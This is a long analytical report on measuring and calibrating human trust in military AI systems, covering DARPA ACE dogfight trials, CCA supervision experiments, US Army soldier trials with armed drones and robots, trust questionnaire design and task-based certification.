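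The researchers also gave the evaluation pilot a battle to manage. Javorsek (2022) explains in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* that the aim was to divide the pilot's attention and measure how the pilot distributed the work. A pilot who trusts the AI can concentrate on the battle, while a wary one keeps looking out of the window to see what the aircraft is doing.

Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes two measures. The first, time per disengagement, was the average time the AI flew before the pilot took control. The second used head and eye tracking to compare the time the pilot spent checking on the AI with the time spent on the battle.

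The L-29 flights carried real risk, which a desktop experiment can't reproduce, but a trained person in the front seat carried out every command and could presumably have refused a dangerous one. Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who worked on the research, said that a pilot who turns on the AI is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm", according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. That was only partly true in the L-29, and evaluation pilots may have watched the AI less closely than they would have alone with it.

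*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports a live-flight experiment with nine evaluation pilots and nine combat scenarios. The pilots did a mission manager's job while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their mental workload in real time and recorded how well they did the job.

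Researchers identified three possible indicators of trust: disengagements, the share of attention that pilots gave to checking the autonomy, and mental workload. They validated these against traditional questionnaires, but concluded that later work still had to sort the measured trust into over-trust, under-trust and appropriate trust. The experiment showed that researchers could collect possible signs of trust during a real flight, but not whether any pilot trusted the agent the right amount.

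Pilots' opinions of an AI also depend on how difficult its opponent is. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022), six students at the Air Force Test Pilot School rated how appropriately an agent behaved in dogfights. A human pilot again carried out its directions. The ratings varied across three levels of adversary difficulty, which a single average would have hidden. With only six raters, though, the result is mainly a reason to ask pilots about each kind of fight separately.

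### What else affects a pilot's eyes and hands

Pilots may check the AI less for reasons unrelated to trust. Suppose a pilot spends 15 seconds of every minute checking the AI's dogfight and 45 on the wider battle. New enemy aircraft then appear on the battle display, and the pilot decides they matter more, leaving only 6 seconds a minute for the dogfight. Checking has fallen by 60%, although the pilot's opinion of the AI hasn't changed.

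A pilot may look outside to plan the battle rather than to check the AI, and workload can rise because of the fight itself. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) studied how workload varies with the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's other tasks and the information on the displays. If a pilot's workload jumps when an enemy gets behind the aircraft, the cause could be distrust of the AI or the danger of the position.

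Takeovers are closer to the decision that matters, but counting them doesn't show whether they were right. Suppose two pilots each supervise 100 three-minute dogfights, and in ten of each pilot's fights the AI gets into trouble that the pilot would have handled better.

| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers when the AI was in trouble | 9 | 2 |
| Takeovers when the AI was doing well | 1 | 8 |
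| Times the pilot left the AI in trouble | 1 | 8 |
| Average time per disengagement | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Both pilots have the same time per disengagement, but only Pilot A knows when to step in. A rise in this figure is also ambiguous. If developers halve the number of dogfights in which the AI gets into trouble, a perfect supervisor's time per disengagement rises to 60 minutes. It also rises to 60 minutes if the AI stays the same and the supervisor starts missing half of its failures.

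Javorsek borrowed the measure from developers of self-driving cars, who count miles per disengagement. His slides present the count as a way to verify a car's performance and to build trust in it. Without other evidence, the count can't separate performance from trust. It indicates how good the car is if the drivers are reliable judges, or something about the drivers if the car's performance is already known.

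An experiment could separate trust from workload by changing only the AI's reliability, then only the battle task. Gaze would be a good measure of trust if it changed much more with the AI's reliability than with the pilot's other work. To measure calibration, the researchers would also need to know whether the AI or the pilot was more likely to succeed at each moment of the fight.

### A system that raised trust

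Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention. Participants did combat-related tasks during live aerial manoeuvres, with and without the system, while autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. The agents' control was simulated, so the experiment covers how pilots supervise an AI they are told to treat as flying, but not how well a learned system fights. ACE partly funded the work.

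With the system on, pilots did their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. However, the increase in trust improved calibration only if pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before.

The other two results don't show whether the pilots' trust is warranted, because complacency could also produce them. A pilot who stops checking the autonomy has more time for other tasks and less to think about, whether or not the autonomy is reliable. A stronger test is whether pilots with the system are better at noticing when the autonomy is about to do something dangerous, and whether they trust the autonomy less when it flies badly.

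Checking less could be either safer or more dangerous. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pilot watches the autonomy for 20 seconds of every minute, at random moments, and can catch a brief fault only by watching when it happens. The pilot catches a third of the faults. An attention system then cuts the watching to 10 seconds a minute but directs the pilot to watch at moments it rates as risky. If 80% of faults happen at those moments, the pilot now catches 80%. If the autonomy fails in ways the system doesn't predict, and only 10% of faults happen at those moments, the pilot catches 10% but might feel just as well supported.

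### Cues in the pilot's helmet

Taylor's company, SoarTech, built displays for ACE that were meant to give pilots better reasons to trust the AI or take over. SoarTech led the first phase of this part of the programme, with support from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the Iowa laboratory, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). SoarTech modelled pilots' trust from their physical responses and how they used the system. In late 2021, comparing that trust with what the AI could do was still the next step.

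SoarTech interviewed pilots, who wanted to know about safety, performance and how the fight was going. It then designed a cue for each, which Taylor describes:

- A situation indicator showed whether the AI considered the aircraft to be on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and which way this was changing.
- The win estimate mentioned earlier gave the AI's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds.
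- A manoeuvre warning showed the direction and strength of a coming turn, with a voice alert if the predicted g-forces passed a limit.

Pilots found the situation indicator useful, and some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. That would keep the display clear until the pilot might need to act, as Okamura and Yamada recommend for warnings about over-trust. But the AI supplies the assessment, so if it fails to detect an enemy getting behind it, the indicator will be wrong just when the pilot needs it.

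The manoeuvre warning did not fully work when pilots evaluated it. Taylor expected it to be more useful in real flight, where pilots feel the g-forces. It would let a pilot looking down at a map brace for a hard turn. It gives the pilot little information about whether the turn is a good idea, so it could make flying with the AI more comfortable without helping the pilot judge the AI any better.

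SoarTech estimated the AI's chance of winning with an outside assessor, which used the AI's past performance in similar situations. The estimate therefore doesn't come from the same model that the AI uses to fight. But the assessor needs enough similar situations to learn from. If it finds 40 earlier fights with the same positions, speeds and fuel, and the AI won 30 of them, the estimate is 75%, but the true chance could be anywhere from about 59% to 87%. Counting less similar fights would narrow that range but bring back the reference-class problem. The record may also come from a simulator, and the AI may fly differently in a real aircraft.

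Taylor reports that data was another obstacle. SoarTech relied heavily on the companies that built the AI programs to supply assessments and predictions of what the programs would do next, and different programs did not produce equivalent data. He concludes that the estimate probably needs to combine an outside assessment with the AI's own. For example, the AI's assessment might show that it is about to try a risky turn, and the outside assessment might add how often such turns have failed. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each assessment when they disagree.

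Even an accurate win estimate omits the AI's risk of being shot down, which the pilot also needs to know. Suppose the estimate shows a 20% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The AI's chance of being shot down in that time could be 2%, with the fight most likely to continue, or it could be 40%. The pilot should probably leave the AI alone in the first case and may want to take over in the second, but only if the pilot would do better from the same position.

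Taylor also points out that a poor display could lower trust in an AI that performs well, and that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes warn the pilot to trust the AI less. A company that judges its display by how much trust it creates would have no reason to include such warnings.

### Real dogfights without a takeover

In December 2022, AI agents from DARPA's ACE program flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing, with a safety pilot on board. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the tests had no major problems, but the results differed in some ways from those in simulation. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School held a separate event on trust using simulators. Flights in the X-62A to calibrate trust were planned for later that year.

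The X-62A later flew dogfights against a crewed aircraft, and the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is good evidence that the AI could fly safely in those tests, but weak evidence of how much the pilots trusted it. The Air Current reports that the conditions were tightly constrained and that a separate system monitored more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft safe, so the pilots could have let the AI fly because they trusted those safeguards.

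A safety pilot also takes over to prevent a crash, not to avoid losing a mock fight, so an AI could lose every dogfight without a takeover. Officials declined to give the AI's win/loss ratio, citing national security (Breaking Defense, 2024), so nobody outside the programme can compare pilots' trust with how well the AI fought.

Javorsek's slides raise the question of how much flying would be enough. They cite an estimate that proving a self-driving car at least as trustworthy as a human driver would take 275 million miles of driving. When a system has had no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate. For 275 million miles, that limit is about 1.1 failures per 100 million miles. Aircraft can't accumulate nearly that many miles. An AI would have to fly about 3,000 hours without a failure to show that it fails no more than once per 1,000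 flight hours, and it would have to start again if an update changed how it flew.

Javorsek notes that the Air Force had only one or two suitable test aircraft and proposes converting full squadrons of crewed aircraft for testing. Pilots could use the AI for limited jobs first, as drivers used cruise control before self-driving cars, while staying ready to take over. This would produce evidence of how pilots and AI work together in many more conditions. Testers would still need to record whether each takeover was right, as well as count the takeovers.

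### From one AI to several aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. The pilots supervising them will have less direct evidence of what the AI is doing than the evaluation pilots in the L-29 had, because they will see the CCAs mainly as symbols on a screen and can't feel a bad turn as a pilot on board can. TWZ's *Skunk Works tests sees AI-enabled L-29 jets fly mock air-to-air mission* describes a test in which a battle manager in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which then worked together against two mock enemies.

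Researchers at CAE, a training and simulation company, studied this kind of supervision in two experiments presented at I/ITSEC, a military simulation conference. They wanted to measure trust repeatedly without stopping the task. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Continuous Online Numerical Score, a trust rating that people could update at any time during a mission.

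They give two reasons why a questionnaire may disagree with what people do. Most questionnaires measure trust, while accepting advice is reliance. And people usually answer the questionnaire after the task, when their trust may have changed. Both reasons also apply to Highland's use of questionnaires to validate gaze and takeover measures in flight. Agreement between the questionnaires and those measures is reassuring, but disagreement would not show which was wrong.

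The 28 participants in the first experiment were civilians and people with military experience, including five who had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. They used simulated drones to find survivors of a tornado in Houston and bring them supplies. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight over a larger area. The software recommended flight paths, and its advice switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. The experimenters set the quality of the advice, so the software was not a learned system.

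Participants could inspect each path before accepting or rejecting it. If they accepted without looking, the software picked a recommendation at random. Participants showed high-trust behaviour more often when they reported high trust, so their ratings were relevant to their decisions. Outcomes were significantly worse under higher workload.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) moved the method to an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots, averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience each used a cockpit tablet to command four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) to find and destroy enemy air defences. Each mission had five possible targets, some of them decoys, and the tablet showed a confidence score for each based on the CCAs' combined sensor data. Participants were to treat a score above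 80% as a recommendation to attack.

The experimenters made some of the scores misleading. Participants could check the data from each CCA's sensors, and they received a message after each decision showing whether they had been right. In two of the four missions, fishing boats also turned hostile, and participants had to steer around them. Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet at any time, and it blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds.

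| Mission | Recommendations, in order | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three wrong, then two right | 40% |
| 2 | All right | 100% |
| 3 | Three right, then two wrong | 60% |
| 4 | All wrong | 0% |

Trust averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, much higher than the 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. This report's table follows the paper's results section. The paper's design table gives different sequences for missions 3 and 4, with every recommendation wrong in mission 3, but that would mean people trusted a system that was always wrong about as much as one that was always right.

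Scielzo and Lin conclude that the system's accuracy at the start of a mission anchored people's trust, and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly shift it. If so, people over-trusted the system by the end of mission 3 and under-trusted it by the end of mission 1. But the mission that began well also had more correct recommendations overall, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a good start from that of a better record. Comparing two missions with the same number of correct recommendations in opposite orders would separate the two effects.

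People followed the system's recommendations less when the recommendations were bad, which suggests some calibration. They also identified fewer targets and decoys correctly in those missions, so their lower trust did not fully protect them from bad advice. Prompt feedback on whether their decisions were right probably helped them, and pilots in combat would seldom get it.

Trust scores from a questionnaire after each mission correlated significantly with accuracy (0.41) and with following recommendations (0.48), but the live trust rating had no significant relationship with performance. Scielzo and Lin interpret this as higher trust leading to better performance when the recommendations were good. A simpler explanation is that good recommendations raised both trust and performance.

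The heart-rate data show how hard it is to find a physical sign of trust. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors, and experimenter error lost more data, so only the pilots' readings were usable. Their heart rates within 30 seconds of a message about the result, before or after, differed from those during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but only about 7% of the standard deviation, far too small to show whether a particular pilot trusted the system at a particular moment. The messages also told pilots whether they had just destroyed a real target, which could change their heart rate regardless of how much they trusted the CCAs.

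The extra work had less effect than the researchers expected, perhaps because avoiding the boats was too easy. In mission 1, though, people who reported a higher workload followed fewer recommendations. The other three missions didn't show this pattern, so it could be chance. If it is real, anyone who measured trust by how often people followed recommendations could mistake busy people for distrustful ones.

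Pilots scored higher than the other participants on a questionnaire about general willingness to trust technology (3.96 versus 3.58). They were also about 17 years older on average, so their flying experience may not explain the difference.

In *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, French researchers looked for under-trust and over-trust in a narrower task, fighter pilots' use of AI software that plans flight paths. They turned the cases of miscalibrated trust into design guidelines. Individual cases can show a designer what to change, which an average trust rating can't.

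### Preparing pilots for CCAs in 2026

The Air Force now has two CCA designs in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It plans to bring them into service around the end of the decade and have at least 500 by 2032, according to *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air. They have controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit, and an MQ-20 drone in a mock combat mission. In a July 2026 test, an Anduril aircraft fired a missile at a digital target with humans overseeing weapon release, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

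Pilots may also have to learn how more than one AI behaves. The Air Force's June 2026 contracts set up a marketplace for CCA software from six vendors. If two aircraft of the same type run different software, a pilot's experience with one may not apply to the other. Anyone building a common display could also face SoarTech's difficulty with unequal data. DARPA plans to test several AI agents in live flight on modified F-16s, aiming to let pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

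Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, argued in July 2026 that pilots should build trust in collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) over time, through exercises and, above all, simulation. According to Military Times, he considers simulators with people in the cockpits the best tool because pilots can complete many more trials in them. Pilots could practise with a CCA that has lost its data link or misidentified a target, and see enough failures to learn what those failures have in common.

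Kendall said that in the simulations, the side with CCAs was winning easily without losing any crewed fighters. That result supports buying CCAs but doesn't show when a pilot should rely on one, because a team can win while trusting its CCAs too much in situations that the simulated enemy never exploits. A pilot who trains in a simulator also learns how the simulated CCA behaves, and both the X-62A flights and Javorsek's warning suggest that the real one will behave somewhat differently.

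The software can also change quickly. Kendall recalled a flight in an AI-modified F-16 and said its testers could collect data, run a million simulations overnight, adjust the software and fly again the next day. Pilots would have to update their mental models of it just as fast.

Kendall also worries that the Air Force will use early setbacks in its Red Flag exercises as an excuse to retreat from CCAs. The overcorrection after the second Patriot shootdown makes that worry reasonable. But a setback can also show which missions a CCA isn't ready for. If CCAs escort fighters well but identify targets badly, the Air Force could keep using them as escorts while it works on identification.

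Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned at I/ITSEC on 1 December 2026 that the service could end up "drowning people in the data" once it connects everything. He wants pilots to have simple, intuitive choices even when the systems behind them are complex. Like Kendall, he favours using virtual experiments to find errors before risking lives.

Simple choices would reduce pilots' workload, but a display that hides too much could leave them with no basis for checking a recommendation. In the CAE simulator, people could catch a misleading combined confidence score by looking at the data from each aircraft.

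How much a pilot can check also depends on the number of aircraft. Officials and companies have suggested three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, while Hartzler and colleagues cite research finding that one person can actively control at most four drones. Suppose each CCA sends one recommendation a minute and a proper check takes 12 seconds. With three CCAs, the pilot spends 36 seconds of every minute checking. With eight, checking everything would take 96 seconds, so even with no time set aside for flying, the pilot has to accept or ignore at least three recommendations a minute without checking them. If the pilot accepts them, a system that measures trust by counting acceptances will record high trust in CCAs that the pilot has had no time to judge.

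## Soldiers using armed drones and robots in US Army trials

The US Army has also studied infantry soldiers' trust in the armed drones and ground robots they may have to fight alongside. The research was part of the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute launched in 2023. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* explains that there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI. The Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory, at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, took on the weapons part of the problem.

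In April 2025 the center published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, according to *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026), a research log on AI terminology. The guidebook defines calibrated trust as a process in which people strive for an ideal state, where a person places "an appropriate amount of trust in machine intelligence based on its strengths and weaknesses", as quoted in *Expanded Vocabulary Research*. This leaves room for task-specific trust, but if calibration is a process, it is hard to say when a unit has achieved it. JFAC, a Pentagon software and hardware assurance body, defines calibrated trust as the alignment of one party's willingness to trust with the other's trustworthiness, which is easier to test.

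Testing whether soldiers' trust in a machine matches its performance requires measuring both how far they trust it to do a specific job and how well it does that job. The center's guidebook draws on emerging measures for this. In September 2025, OUSD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* still described measures of human-autonomy teaming as immature.

### Six events with soldiers

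*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory's work with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. The paper calls the weapons AI-enabled but does not explain how much of their behaviour came from training on data, so some may not have been learned systems.

| Event | Soldiers | What they used | When they rated their trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Imaginary armed drones and four-legged robots | After each scenario |
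| Drone demonstrations | 10 | Four drone capabilities | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | A simulated armed drone and four-legged robot | After using them |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Armed drones with simulated munitions | For 11 of them: before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | A four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
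| Live fire | 24 | A drone (18 soldiers) or an armed four-legged robot (6) | Before and after training, and after hands-on use |

In the table-top exercise, soldiers led by a retired general planned an attack and the seizure of a foothold. The first version of each mission had no robots. The second had four armed robots and five armed drones, which the Army might have by 2030, and the third had eight robots and ten drones, as projected for 2040. Nobody had seen these machines work, so the soldiers' ratings could show what they hoped or feared but not whether their trust was calibrated.

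The soldiers at the drone demonstrations already had extensive experience with autonomous systems. Over two days they assembled drones and took them apart, watched live fire, and heard explanations of failures. This gave them a better basis for a mental model of the drones than a briefing would, although four demonstrations are too few to show how often a drone fails.

The laboratory reused the terrain from the table-top exercise in the virtual environment and built in mistakes that soldiers and machines had made at earlier events. It recorded how well soldiers performed, how much they relied on the equipment, and how they answered questionnaires. Of the six events, this one gave the researchers the best chance to compare what soldiers said with what they did.

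The force-on-force exercises, in which units fight each other with simulated weapons, lasted three weeks and took place by day and night. Eleven members of one platoon rated their trust in the drone four times, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from that of using the drone. Researchers also lived alongside the operators for a month and recorded them with body cameras and microphones as they planned, carried out and reviewed missions.

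At the engineering event, a common network linked new sensors, weapons, vehicles and radios, and a platoon then used the combined system in exercises. When something goes wrong in such a system, a soldier can find it hard to tell what caused it. A robot that stops because its radio link has dropped may look the same as one that can't find a path.

The live-fire trial had the most informative design. Eighteen soldiers used drones to drop training rounds on stationary targets, in three groups whose drones had different levels of success. The researchers could therefore have checked whether trust followed performance, as Jacovi and Miller propose. But the trial ended when all three drones broke. The laboratory also planned for six other soldiers to fire the four-legged robot's weapon at stationary targets. The robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six adjusted its sights and completed a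 round of practice.

Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones an important data point on trust. But they publish no trust scores from this or any other event, so it is unclear whether or how much the soldiers' trust fell afterwards.

The breakdowns matter to a soldier even if they had nothing to do with AI. Suppose a drone's recogniser picks the right target 95% of the time, but the drone completes only 70% of its flights. If the two are independent, the drone does the whole job 66.5% of the time. A soldier who refuses to depend on it may be well calibrated about the drone but look distrustful in a test of the recogniser alone.

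### Why the laboratory wrote its own questions

Researchers already had several general questionnaires about trust in machines, and one of the best known is a scale by Jian and colleagues. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), a guide to testing small drones, uses nine statements from that scale, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". People rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). In the Trust of Automated Systems Test, which Wojton and colleagues introduced in 2020, people report how well they understand a system and how well they think it performs.

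The Jian wording is partly about character, including whether a system has "integrity", and could almost describe a person. The newer test is closer to an operator's mental model, because a soldier can report that a drone performs well but that they don't understand its limits. The questions in both tests are about "the system" as a whole, so a soldier who trusts a drone to scout but not to fire has to combine the two opinions into one answer.

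One of the Jian statements, "The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome," is especially awkward for weapons. One soldier might agree because the drone could hit friendly troops, and another because it is good at hitting the enemy. The scale would count both answers as distrust, even though the second soldier trusts the weapon.

Mezzacappa and colleagues object that general questions miss what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle, where stress is high and mistakes can kill. They also point out that the data behind the existing scales came mostly from civilians, or from young service members with little operational experience. Adding "on this mission" to a general scale would help with the first objection, but testers still couldn't tell whether a low score came from fear of friendly fire or from doubt that the drone would arrive.

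The laboratory wrote its own questions with help from a major and a senior sergeant whom it reached through the military academy at West Point. They named actions that could get people killed:

- staying concealed;
- avoiding fratricide, which means killing one's own side;
- giving proper covering fire;
- guarding a flank;
- carrying out an order to kill without constant supervision.

Soldiers could compare the AI with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier they rely on, and explain each answer. The comparison is useful because a commander often has to choose between sending a machine and sending a person. It also resembles Okamura and Yamada's test for over-trust, except that the alternative to the machine is another soldier rather than the operator.

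### Four factors that did not fit together

The laboratory then checked its questionnaire with factor analysis, which identifies groups of questions that people tend to answer in related ways. If soldiers who expect a robot to guard a flank also expect it to stay concealed, the questions about those two behaviors probably share an underlying factor. The data came from a total of 67 soldiers in the force-on-force exercises, the engineering event and the virtual environment.

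The analysis produced four factors. The first concerned whether the machine followed the mission plan and worked properly, the second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but they were negatively related to it. Mezzacappa and colleagues call this odd and conclude that the questionnaire may not measure trust clearly.

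The main problem is that positive questions about trust did not relate to the other factors in a way that the researchers could interpret. Finding several factors is not a fault in itself. Soldiers could reasonably expect a robot to follow its route and still think it dangerous to stand near, and a single total would hide that. The separate factor for comparisons with a soldier also makes sense, since people can think well of a robot and still prefer a person. The negative sign alone is weak evidence of a problem, because an analyst can reverse the sign of a whole factor without changing how well it fits the data.

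The researchers suspect that some questions were confusing or double-barrelled, meaning that they asked two things at once. An invented example is "I trust the drone to find the enemy and avoid friendly troops." Someone who trusts the drone only to find the enemy has no good answer. Such wording is particularly harmful in a questionnaire about task-specific trust, which is supposed to measure trust in each task separately.

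The sample may have contributed too. Sixty-seven soldiers is a small number for finding four factors, and they had used different systems, including planning software with no weapon. Some of the groupings could reflect differences between a drone and a robot dog rather than differences in how soldiers think about trust. The conference presentation *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) listed only the first two factors.

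### What a valid questionnaire would have to show

In a better questionnaire, each question would cover one task, and soldiers would all have to understand it in the same way. A failure should then lower scores mainly for the tasks it affects. If a drone breaks because its frame is weak, soldiers should expect fewer completed flights, but their trust in its ability to recognise friendly troops should hardly change. If all the scores fall together, either distrust has spread across tasks or the questionnaire is measuring a general mood.

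Trust scores should also match behaviour. Soldiers who say they trust a drone to guard a flank should be more willing to leave the flank to it than soldiers who say they don't. This can be tested only when soldiers have a choice. If a soldier flies a drone because the Army is holding an exercise to evaluate it, that reveals little about the soldier's trust. Researchers have recorded gaze and takeovers with fighter pilots, and these measures could add evidence, though workload affects them too.

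A trust questionnaire can be valid even if its scores don't match the machine's measured performance. A soldier who over-trusts a bad drone should get a high trust score, and researchers may be using the questionnaire to find such mismatches. To measure a mismatch, though, they need trust and performance in the same units, and a rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with a success rate of 70%.

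One solution is to ask soldiers for a number. Suppose a soldier predicts the results of 20 drops on each of two kinds of target:

| Target | Hits the soldier expects | Actual hits | Trust minus performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 5 points |
| Moving vehicle | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 40 points |

The gap for stationary vehicles could easily be due to chance. For moving vehicles, six hits in 20 are consistent with a true rate between about 12% and 54%, so the soldier's estimate of 70% is too high. A general rating of "dependable" would not show that the soldier over-trusts the system on only one of the two tasks.

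An Army trial of armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 shows why both measurements are needed. Brewer, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that crews often reached qualifying gunnery scores, although their subjective trust ratings were only low to moderate. The crews may have trusted the vehicles too little. But a gunnery score measures the crew and the vehicle together, so good crews may have qualified by working around faults that gave them sound reasons for doubt.

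A new questionnaire is also worth developing only if it predicts trust better than the general ones. The general questionnaire that Soh and colleagues used was poor at predicting trust in new kinds of task, so researchers should test a weapon questionnaire on missions that soldiers have not yet seen the machine perform.

The virtual environment could supply some of this evidence, because the laboratory recorded trust, reliance and performance for the same 26 soldiers. The laboratory was still processing its data when the 2025 paper came out, and no later results from the soldiers appear to be public. Elsewhere, in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) presented work on testing a questionnaire that takes context into account. They criticise earlier research for treating trust as one-way and measuring it in a single context.

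### What soldiers want to know first

The laboratory also surveyed soldiers about autonomous weapons in general between December 2023 and September 2024. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that they were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and finding targets than for killing. Some would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let AI identify and attack targets by itself. One piece of advice to engineers in Mezzacappa's presentation was "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Soldiers worried about batteries, weather and lost connections, and judged the whole weapon rather than its AI alone.

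In written answers, soldiers wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for friendly troops and civilians. Two smaller surveys, of 22 and 10 soldiers, asked how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report. The answers averaged 70–80%. If the AI's confidence is accurate, reports made with 75% confidence are wrong one time in four, which seems hard to reconcile with the demand for 90% accuracy.

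However, the average may combine answers about different decisions. The survey of 22 soldiers covered several steps between finding a target and attacking it, and the target could be a person, a vehicle or a four-legged robot. A soldier might sensibly take a closer look at a target at 60% confidence but refuse to fire at 95%. Mezzacappa and colleagues urge caution because so few people answered. They also admit that many of their questions invited abstract speculation, and want future surveys to ask soldiers about specific functions of a specific weapon they have used or at least seen demonstrated.

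Soldiers asked for success and failure rates "in similar missions". Decision-makers most wanted to try a weapon themselves in many difficult conditions, and next most valued the accounts of soldiers who had done so. They also wanted test results from people with no stake in the weapon. Mezzacappa and colleagues propose putting this information in databases that are easy for commanders and operators to consult. The databases would need to record the conditions and cause of each failure. An entry listing only that three drones broke would not help a commander decide whether to use the same model in the rain.

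## Approving autonomous systems task by task

Soldiers in the Army's trials wanted to know how often a weapon had succeeded and failed in missions like their own. To produce such figures, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), recommends task-based certification in its September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems. Under this method, testers approve a system only for the tasks it has shown it can do. The guidebook offers government test teams non-binding advice. It covers machines that act physically, whether they learned their behaviour or follow complex rules, but not software that only advises people, such as a recogniser that marks tanks for an analyst.

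### What testers have to find out

The guidebook separates a person's trust from the machine's trustworthiness, which testers can measure more objectively. A trustworthy machine must do its job well, safely and reliably. People must also be able to understand and control it, and it should report problems it can't handle.

Test reports should list the conditions in which a system works, those in which it fails, and those in which its performance is unknown. The unknowns are easy to omit, but if a report lists only passes and failures, a commander has to guess how the system will perform in any condition the testers never tried.

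Under the older approach, testers check a system against separate technical requirements. A drone can meet its requirements for flight time, radio range and camera resolution and still miss trucks. Task-based certification tests the whole job:

1. Testers break the task into smaller ones.
2. They build realistic scenarios, live or simulated, that include threats and unexpected events.
3. They choose measures, such as accuracy, time taken and safety.
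4. They run the tests, adjust the system and the scenarios, and test again.
5. They certify the system for limited use on the tasks it does well enough.
6. They extend the certificate as the system improves, and update the standards as technology and test methods change.

OUSD(R&E) compares task-by-task approval to the way people gain qualifications as they progress through training. The comparison is imperfect because a learned recogniser's certificate has to state conditions that a person's licence leaves out. An examiner who passes a driver on dry roads can assume that the driver will recognise a truck in the rain, because nearly everyone can, but no one can assume this of a learned recogniser.

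The guidebook also lists the method's drawbacks. Realistic scenarios take time, money and expertise to build, and judging performance can be subjective, especially when a task involves complex decisions. The method also assumes that the system will keep improving, which some uses don't require. The account of the method cites no trials, and the one resource it recommends is a 2014 framework for setting requirements for information systems. Task-based certification is a sensible proposal, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

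### A drone certified for daytime roads

A hypothetical army wants a small unarmed drone to search for military vehicles and report their locations. It requires the drone to find at least 85% of them, because its scout patrols find that many. The guidebook recommends basing standards on human performance, but warns that human standards may not exist or may not suit a machine. The army also limits false reports, because a drone could otherwise meet the 85% requirement by reporting every vehicle it saw.

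Testers fly the drone past one vehicle per flight. The third column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate.

| Conditions | Vehicles found | Possible true rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, dry, daytime | 193 of 200 | 93–99% | Works |
| Open road, rain, daytime | 18 of 20 | 68–99% | Unknown |
| Town, night | 24 of 40 | 43–75% | Fails |
| Open road, night | No tests | Any | Unknown |

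The drone is certified only for dry daytime roads. In rain, it found 90% of the vehicles, which is above the requirement, but 20 flights are too few to rule out a much lower true rate.

Breaking the task down shows the developers what to fix. At night in the town, the drone flew its route correctly on 39 of 40 flights, but its recogniser missed 15 vehicles that were in the camera's view, so better navigation would barely help.

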